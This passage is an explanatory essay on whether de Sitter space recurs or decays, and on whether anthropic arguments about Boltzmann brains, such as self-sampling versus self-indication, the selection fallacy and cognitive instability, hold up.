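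Their proposal avoids the contradiction at step 2. If L gives zero on every physical state, exp(iL) leaves each one unchanged, so F is always 1 and no suitable |α⟩ exists. Goheer and colleagues also require the de Sitter vacuum to be symmetric, but they allow L to change other states of the doubled system. The theorem's algebra therefore still holds, and the disagreement is over which states are physical.

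The proposal's drawback is that nothing changes with t, because H is one of the generators that must be zero. Change can only be described as one thing relative to another, such as a detector's reading when space has a certain size. Giddings and Marolf measure time from the moment when the universe is smallest. Space grows without limit on either side of that moment, so they see no reason for recurrences. Freak observers remain a problem, though. In the whole of space, even the heaviest possible ones become common after a time of about R × S, around 10^130 years for a universe like ours. Within one patch, this takes about R × exp(S).

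Some recent calculations lead to a more extreme claim, that a closed universe has only one quantum state. That state would be trivially symmetric, but it couldn't account for the variety we see. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) reviews attempts to recover more states by treating an observer separately. The number of states then depends partly on the observer's entropy, which the review calls a seemingly ad hoc limit. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) also finds, in a particular model of a closed universe, that an observer's presence requires more than one state. In *It from Bit*, Zhao (2026) argues that the one-state and many-state descriptions are both right. On this view, the single state belongs to a more abstract description of whole universes, and an observer inside de Sitter space still has a finite number of states. Zhao demonstrates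 this in a highly simplified, one-dimensional model. If it also holds in a realistic theory, the older result about finite systems applies to the observer's states, and the full symmetry can't act on them nontrivially.

### Decay before a recurrence

Goheer and colleagues favour the view that de Sitter space always decays before it recurs. At first they had no calculation to support it. In early 2003, Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi worked out how de Sitter vacua could arise in string theory and how fast they would decay, and Goheer and colleagues added a simplified version of the decay estimate to their paper.

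String theory has vacua with zero energy. A de Sitter vacuum can decay into one of them if it gets over or through the energy barrier in between. Suppose the whole patch fluctuates to the top of the barrier. For a moment it is a de Sitter space with a higher energy density, a smaller horizon and a lower entropy S₁. If the original entropy is S₀, the rate of such fluctuations is about

exp(S₁ − S₀).

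A recurrence happens at a rate of about exp(−S₀), so the patch decays first. With a barrier at 10^−10 of the Planck density, S₁ would be about 10^10 and the patch would decay exp(10^10) times sooner than it recurs. Decay also changes the spectrum. Each energy level of an unstable vacuum has a width, like the energy of a radioactive nucleus, and this width is typically much larger than the gap between levels. The levels therefore overlap, and the theorem no longer applies.

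The lifetime in this estimate is far too long to prevent Boltzmann brains. A lifetime of exp(10^120 − 10^10) is still essentially exp(10^120), so brains that form at Carroll's rate of exp(−10^66) would appear about exp(10^120) times before the patch decayed. To avoid them, the patch would have to decay within about exp(10^66) years. The exact figure hardly matters, since *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space* (2008) puts the exponent for a brain between 10^20 and 10^50, which would require the patch to decay even sooner.

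Nomura (2015), in *A Note on Boltzmann Brains*, states the two requirements separately. If no de Sitter vacuum is truly stable, the decay rate Γ must satisfy

Γ ≳ 1/t_rec,

where t_rec is the recurrence time. If ordinary observers are to outnumber Boltzmann brains, it must also satisfy

Γ ≳ Γ_BB/n,

where Γ_BB is the rate at which brains form and n is the number of ordinary observers, both counted within one patch.

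Counting over the whole of space makes the requirement even stricter. A vacuum decays through bubbles of new vacuum, which expand at nearly the speed of light. If the bubbles are too rare, the space between them grows faster than they can fill it, and the volume in which brains can form increases forever. Carroll estimates that preventing this takes at least roughly one bubble per Hubble volume (a region about the size of the observable universe) per Hubble time (over ten billion years). Even at that rate, the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth in a century would be only about 10^−8.

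Physicists have no general reason to expect decay that fast, because the low-energy physics that lets brains form seems unrelated to the high-energy physics that sets the decay rate. In *Vacua Morghulis* (2016), Freivogel and Kleban (a co-author of both 2002 papers) argue that if the two are independent and brains must never dominate, it is natural to suppose that every de Sitter vacuum with a large horizon has a much faster route to decay than the one above. They note that such a route would be necessary but not sufficient to avoid the brains.

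Nomura thinks that the second condition may be unnecessary. The usual calculation of Γ_BB assumes that ordinary particles in empty de Sitter space are in thermal motion. On his view, the heat belongs to the hidden microscopic states of the vacuum and shows up when something else, such as a detector, interacts with them. The states' own dynamics may be unable to support thought. If so, brains would form no faster than recurrences happen, and a patch that met the first condition could easily meet the second. Unlike Boddy and colleagues, Nomura allows the vacuum to change at the microscopic level. But nobody knows how those microscopic states behave, so his proposal is only a possibility.

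### Whether recurrences can be observed, or need to happen

Banks, Fischler and Paban (2002), in *Recurrent Nightmares*, argue that no experiment could detect a recurrence. A measuring device needs a pointer with many particles, so that quantum effects don't move it at random. But a device with too much matter collapses into a black hole, so a device of size r can have an entropy of at most about r^(3/2) in Planck units. Its pointer jumps by quantum tunnelling after a time of about exp(r^(3/2)). Even if the device could fill a patch like ours, with r = 10^60, the record would be lost after exp(10^90), long before a recurrence at exp(10^120).

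Many slightly different Hamiltonians would then agree with every possible measurement. Goheer and colleagues note that this could restore the symmetry if the differences between patches are too small to detect. They are unsure whether recurrences would then be meaningless or just harder to predict.

Being unable to observe recurrences doesn't rule out Boltzmann brains, because a freak observer doesn't need a record that lasts from one recurrence to the next. At Carroll's rate, brains would form after exp(10^66), when the pointer in this estimate would still work. Real devices would fail much earlier, but their failure wouldn't stop a new brain from forming.

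In August 2026 Banks and Fischler, now with Sidan A, made the stronger claim in *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* that recurrences need not happen at all. They argue that nothing forces the Hamiltonian of a de Sitter patch to stay the same, and they describe a quantum system with finite entropy whose Hamiltonian keeps changing at random. This system shares the large-scale behaviour of de Sitter space but has no recurrences. Step 4 of the proof and the DKS argument both fail for such a system.

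*What does it mean to have a quantum gravitational theory* (Banks 2026) argues against a fixed Hamiltonian partly on the grounds that no object can serve as a clock for a patch indefinitely. Thermal radiation from the horizon slowly pushes even a group of galaxies away from the centre, and the largest known superclusters will collapse into black holes within 10^20 to 10^30 years. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could check whether the Hamiltonian is fixed over a recurrence time, but a weaker reason to think that it changes, since a law could hold for longer than any clock lasts.

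A and colleagues also describe de Sitter universes that decay far too early to recur. Each sits inside a black hole in a larger universe, behind a thin shell. The shell collapses, and the small universe merges with the black hole. Someone at the centre would see the first signs after a time of order R ln(R/δ), where δ is the shell's initial distance from the de Sitter horizon. For a universe like ours, that is about a trillion years if δ is one Planck length, up to a model-dependent factor. Until then, no measurement from inside could reveal the shell.

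## Whether we should reason as typical observers

The GKS theorem does not involve observers, but the DKS argument depends on the assumption that we are typical observers. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to this assumption almost at once. In the mailing-list message *Re: Nature Article*, sent on 15 August 2002, he called the DKS argument "a variant on the Doomsday argument" and said that we should accept it only if we think that type of argument is sound.

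### The comparison with the Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is an attempt to use our birth rank, meaning our place in the order of all humans ever born, to estimate how long humanity will last. About 10^11 people have lived so far. Suppose that humanity either dies out after 2 × 10^11 births in total or survives to reach 2 × 10^14. If we were equally likely to be anyone in the sequence, a rank near 10^11 is a thousand times more likely in the short history than in the long one. Learning our rank therefore multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand, whatever they were before.

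Dai's comparison amounts to this:

| | DKS argument | Doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose that | our world has a true cosmological constant | humanity will not end soon |
| Then a tiny fraction of all observers | see a universe like ours | have birth ranks like ours |
| Conclusion | there is no true cosmological constant | humanity will end soon |

In both columns, the last step relies on the typicality assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. It treats us as drawn from a group of actual observers, which he calls the reference class.

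We can't apply the rule until we choose the class. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, would include every conscious perception. At the other extreme, we could include only observers with exactly our evidence. That would exclude people born in the far future, because they know that their birth ranks differ from ours, and physicists who measure a background temperature of 10 K. Both arguments would then fail, as Dai's comparison would suggest.

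### A worked example

Suppose two theories were equally probable before we measured the background temperature to be 2.7 K. Theory A has n observers, all of whom measure 2.7 K. Theory B has 10^9 n observers, but only one in a million of them, or 1,000n in total, measures 2.7 K.

Self-sampling from all observers favours A by a million to one, because our result is certain in A and has a one-in-a-million chance in B. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, consider only the probability that our data exist somewhere. On their approach, the odds stay even if both theories are certain to contain at least one observer with our data.

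A third rule, the self-indication assumption, gives a theory extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in it. This multiplies the odds for B by a billion, and the rarity of 2.7 K in B then divides them by a million. B ends up ahead by a thousand to one, which is the ratio between the two theories' numbers of observers who share our evidence.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
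|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling from all observers | 1 | 10^−6 | A by a million to one |
| Self-sampling from observers who measure 2.7 K | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Hartle and Srednicki | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Self-indication | n | 1,000n | B by a thousand to one |

Self-indication exactly cancels the Doomsday argument. The long history's probability gains a factor of a thousand because it contains more people, and loses the same factor because our birth rank is less probable among them. In the DKS case, self-indication can more than cancel the argument and favor an eternal universe, since such a universe may contain many more observers with our data than a short-lived one.

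This makes Dai's "only if" slightly too strong. If A and B had equal populations, observing 2.7 K would favour A by a million to one under both self-indication and self-sampling. Someone could therefore reject the Doomsday argument and still count the background temperature as evidence against a theory in which most observers see a higher one. But this doesn't help the DKS argument against a short-lived rival, because there the populations are so unequal.

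Self-indication also has serious problems. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, discusses Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, who must choose between a universe with 10^25 observers and one with 10^(10^25). A philosopher who followed self-indication would be so sure of the larger universe that they would dismiss any observation against it as experimental error. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, gives the example of a medieval peasant who looks at a cloud of a particular shape. Under self-indication, the peasant already has overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because such a universe contains more observers who see that cloud.

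Barlow nevertheless thinks that self-sampling has the worse problems. In one of his examples, four people go to sleep, and one of them, chosen at random, is the "waker". The waker wakes three times during the night, once with each of the others, and a drug erases each waking from memory. Suppose two of the four are now awake together. They have the same information and can discuss it freely, so each should presumably think she has a 1/2 probability of being the waker. Under a rule of the self-sampling type, each gives herself a probability of 1/4 and her companion 3/4.

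### The selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki object to treating us as a random draw. We know that we exist, but we have no evidence that any process selected us from a larger group. They use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as though such a process had occurred. Whether we are typical also depends on the group we are compared with. Humans, for example, are not typical of compact objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms.

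Hartle and Srednicki's main example concerns intelligent life on Jupiter. In Carroll's numerical version, biology gives an even chance that intelligent beings float in Jupiter's atmosphere, and if they exist there are 10^12 of them. With H humans and J Jovians, the typicality assumption multiplies the probability of the Jovian theory by H/(H + J), because we turned out to be human. That leaves the Jovians with less than a one per cent chance of existing, although nobody has looked for them. Hartle and Srednicki add that if finding oneself human were a random draw, the two of them would count as two draws and the factor would have to be squared, which is wrong because the two facts are not independent.

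A preference for typicality has misled people before. In 1698 the astronomer Christiaan Huygens reasoned from the Earth's typicality that the other planets have liquids that serve as water. Hartle and Srednicki allow scientists to give a higher prior probability to theories that make us typical, provided they say so openly.

They apply their own rule to a universe that passes through N cycles, each of which is either red or blue. An observer exists in any given cycle with probability p. In one theory every cycle is red, and in the other only some are. We observe red. On their account, our data are that at least one red cycle contains an observer, which has the probability

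1 − (1 − p)^(N_red),

where N_red is the number of red cycles in the theory. Take 1,000 cycles, only one of them red in the second theory. If p is close to 1, both theories almost guarantee our data, and the odds stay even. If p is far below 1/1,000, the all-red theory is about a thousand times as likely to produce a red observation, and we should prefer it. The typicality assumption gives this second answer whatever the value of p. For Hartle and Srednicki it is correct only when we are probably alone. In an eternal universe we are not, and they cite the DKS argument by name as a case of the selection fallacy.

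### Whether the alternative rule would end cosmology

Page agrees that nothing selected us, but thinks we should still calculate as if something had. He compares this with the many-worlds interpretation, whose supporters use the standard probabilities for outcomes even though they believe every outcome occurs.

His main objection is that Hartle and Srednicki discard part of the evidence. We know that *we* observe certain data, which is more than knowing that someone does. Suppose that one region of the universe contains an observer who sees result 1, and 999 regions contain observers who see result 2. Both results certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But no single observer sees both, so the probabilities of observing them add up to 1. If each region gets equal weight, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999.

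Barlow finds the same mistake in the example of the red and blue cycles. Under Hartle and Srednicki's formula, the probability that we observe red and the probability that we observe blue can add up to more than 1. His corrected calculation assumes 1,000 cycles, only one of which is red in the second theory. If we observe red, that theory has a probability of 1/1,001. Self-sampling and self-indication both give this figure.

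Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, extend the objection to laboratory science. Suppose a theory gives some result a probability of one in a million, and we obtain that result. Normally we would reject the theory. But if a billion laboratories across the universe perform the same experiment, at least one is almost certain to get it. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, our result would then be no evidence against the theory. We could not judge any experiment without knowing how many other laboratories exist, because building a second laboratory would weaken the evidence from the first.

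The theory that everything possible exists is very simple, and it guarantees that our data exist somewhere. Page draws the broader consequence that if this were enough to accept a theory, physicists would have no reason to look for another.

Bousso and colleagues also use typicality to test theories that contain infinitely many observers. In such a theory, a fraction of observers has no definite value until someone specifies how to count them. One proposal, the proper time measure, is to count everything up to a fixed time and then take the limit as that time grows. The number of young regions grows so fast that, for every region as old as ours, there are about exp(10^60) that are 700 million years younger. Most observers should then see a microwave background hotter than 2.7 K, so Bousso and colleagues reject the measure. They could not reject it under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, because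 some observers do see 2.7 K.

These are strong objections to the rule, but they don't determine how wide the reference class should be. The billion laboratories all perform the same experiment, while the Jovians need not resemble us at all. We could therefore assume we are typical among people who make the same measurement and still refuse to rule out Jovians without looking for them. The DKS argument would still work under this restriction, since the physicists in its 10 K worlds also measure the background temperature. But so would the Doomsday argument, since people who work out their birth ranks make the same measurement as one another.

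### Freak observers who share our data

A narrow reference class excludes freak observers who see something different from us, such as a 10 K background or a random jumble of sensations, but not those whose experiences match ours exactly. If brains form at any steady rate forever, some will have every memory and sensation you have now.

Carroll thinks these duplicates are the real problem. He adopts the statistician Radford Neal's rule that we should use all our data and treat ourselves as a random draw only from observers who share it. The rule gives us no reason to doubt that Jovians exist. But in a universe that fluctuates forever, nearly all observers with our data are fluctuations.

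Feynman's test of checking for disorder wherever we look next does not help here, because most observers who remember having just checked the microwave background and found it still there are also fluctuations.

In later work, Hartle and Srednicki allowed a theory to come with a separate assumption about which of its observers we are. We could then accept an eternal universe and assume that we are among the ordinary observers. Carroll objects that this assumption refers to whether the apparent evidence of a big bang is genuine, which no observer can check.

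Carroll rejects such universes on different grounds. If your knowledge of physics leads you to believe that you live in one, you should conclude that you are probably a fluctuation whose knowledge of physics, including the cosmological model you started from, came together by chance. You then no longer have any reason to believe the model. Such a theory could be true, but nobody could be justified in believing it. Carroll calls it cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. He recommends giving all such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

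This argument still requires us to be typical of observers who share our data, but not of all observers, so it avoids the Jovian objection.

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen, whose criticism Maggiani endorses, replies that instability doesn't make a theory improbable. If a conspiracy controlled all your evidence, including your evidence about the conspiracy, you could never have good evidence-based reasons to believe in it. But it might still deserve more than a negligible probability if it were plausible in itself and explained what you see.

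Maggiani reports another objection, from an earlier draft by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose that engineers build a machine that creates vast numbers of deceived minds, perhaps as computer simulations, if its sensors detect a nuclear war. A nuclear war would then create a world in which most observers are deceived. If we must give such worlds almost no probability, we should accept one of two unbelievable conclusions, either that the machine prevents nuclear war or that something will always stop the engineers from building it.

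### Whether the instability is real

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that there is no instability. He imagines that you swallow a pill from a bottle you think is aspirin and then read the label. It names a drug, Labelscramble, that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you seem to lose your reason for believing it. But if you don't believe that you took the drug, you have no reason to distrust your eyes, and so you have reason to believe the label again.

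What you should conclude depends on what you thought beforehand:

- If you had ruled out every other way of seeing such a label, you should be certain that you took the drug. You would not have seen those words otherwise, and this reason doesn't depend on your being able to read labels.
- If there were many other suspicious explanations, such as a labelling mistake or failing eyesight, you should conclude that something is wrong without being confident about what.
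- If the drug produces random strings of 100 characters, a readable label is strong evidence that you did not take it.

Elga thinks the third case is probably the closest to ours. Boltzmann brains form at random, so they can have a far wider range of experiences than humans, and most of those experiences would make no sense. Coherent experiences like yours are much more likely if you are a human in a small universe than if you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. So you should conclude that the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, even if your astronomical data seem to show that it is large. This conclusion is stable and close to the one Dyson and colleagues reached.

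Elga acknowledges that the calculation assumes something like self-sampling. Under self-indication, the extra observers in the large universe would make that universe so much more probable that the result could reverse. Elga also shows that rejecting indifference between yourself and your duplicates leads to a different but equally stable view, on which you are an ordinary human in a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

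Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, defend that position. They write the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain (BB) rather than an ordinary observer (OO), given your total evidence E, as

P(BB|E)/P(OO|E) = P(BB)/P(OO) × P(E|BB)/P(E|OO).

Before learning any cosmology, you presumably thought it very unlikely that you were a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed at random. If your initial odds were 1 to 100, they would become even only if a Boltzmann brain were a hundred times more likely than an ordinary observer to have your evidence. But a Boltzmann brain is less likely to have it, because your experiences are coherent, so the odds fall. They fall even if what you have observed is excellent evidence that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber everyone else.

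Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that your evidence could support a universe full of Boltzmann brains without supporting the claim that you are one, even if such a universe would make that claim likelier. This seems odd, but support doesn't always pass along a chain. Learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it likelier that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it likelier that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it did not land on 3 or 4.

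Their view requires you to believe that nearly everyone with exactly your experiences is a Boltzmann brain and still be confident that you are an exception. Maggiani, drawing on the philosopher David Builes, sees no basis for this confidence. You and your duplicates live in the same universe and have the same evidence, so the idea that you are an ordinary observer is no simpler than the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain, and it explains nothing more.

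A more important gap for cosmology is that Dogramaci and Schoenfield count anyone who perceives their surroundings reliably as an ordinary observer, including people in a galaxy that formed by chance. They defend your belief that there is a table in front of you, but they didn't set out to show that our galaxy has the history astronomers describe. Their argument therefore doesn't answer the original DKS worry about whole worlds that fluctuate into existence.

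### Changing the model or the prior

Maggiani's own proposal, from 2025, is to stop applying the standard cosmological model to the extremely distant future. Physicists already treat quantum field theory as an effective theory, which works within a certain range and needs a deeper theory beyond it. Maggiani thinks the standard cosmological model has a similar limit. Astronomers have tested it over billions of years, but those tests are no evidence that it holds for the much longer time needed to make a Boltzmann brain. The deeper theory might include the decay of our vacuum, or a form of dark energy that eventually tears the universe apart or lets it collapse.

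On this view, data can support the standard model within its range without supporting an eternal de Sitter space. But this doesn't show that the deeper theory contains no Boltzmann brains. Maggiani accepts that many theories could contain them and that the combined probability of these theories might not be small. Ruling out all such theories still requires a prior assumption against scepticism.

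In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a September 2026 paper on machine learning, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland reject the demand for a model without Boltzmann brains. They argue that the same sceptical problem arises in any universe if we start by treating every sequence of future observations as equally likely. Past order then gives us no reason to expect more of it, and we should expect our surroundings to become disordered at once. Even complete control over the laws of physics would not help, as long as entropy could never fall.

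To make any predictions, then, we need a prior that favours some possibilities over others. Ebtekar and colleagues choose a universal prior, which gives more weight to observations that a short computer program can generate. They cite work by Hutter and the physicist Markus Müller showing that people who reason this way would regard themselves as ordinary observers, even if they knew that their universe was full of Boltzmann brains. The number of Boltzmann brains in a model would then be no reason to reject it.

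*Realism about the external world* (2026) treats the duplicates similarly. On the view it describes, you are a "self state", roughly the information you have at this moment, rather than an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain. Both kinds of observer represent that state, and it makes no sense to ask which of them you are. You can still ask what you will learn next, such as whether life on Earth will continue as usual or you will feel a blast of hot radiation as everything around you disintegrates.

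The weakness of a universal prior is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so with a suitable language almost any preference can be described as a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and tie the choice of language to the information and computing methods available to us. Carroll's near-zero prior for universes full of Boltzmann brains is also a choice made before considering any data, so no measurement of the background radiation could settle which of them is right.
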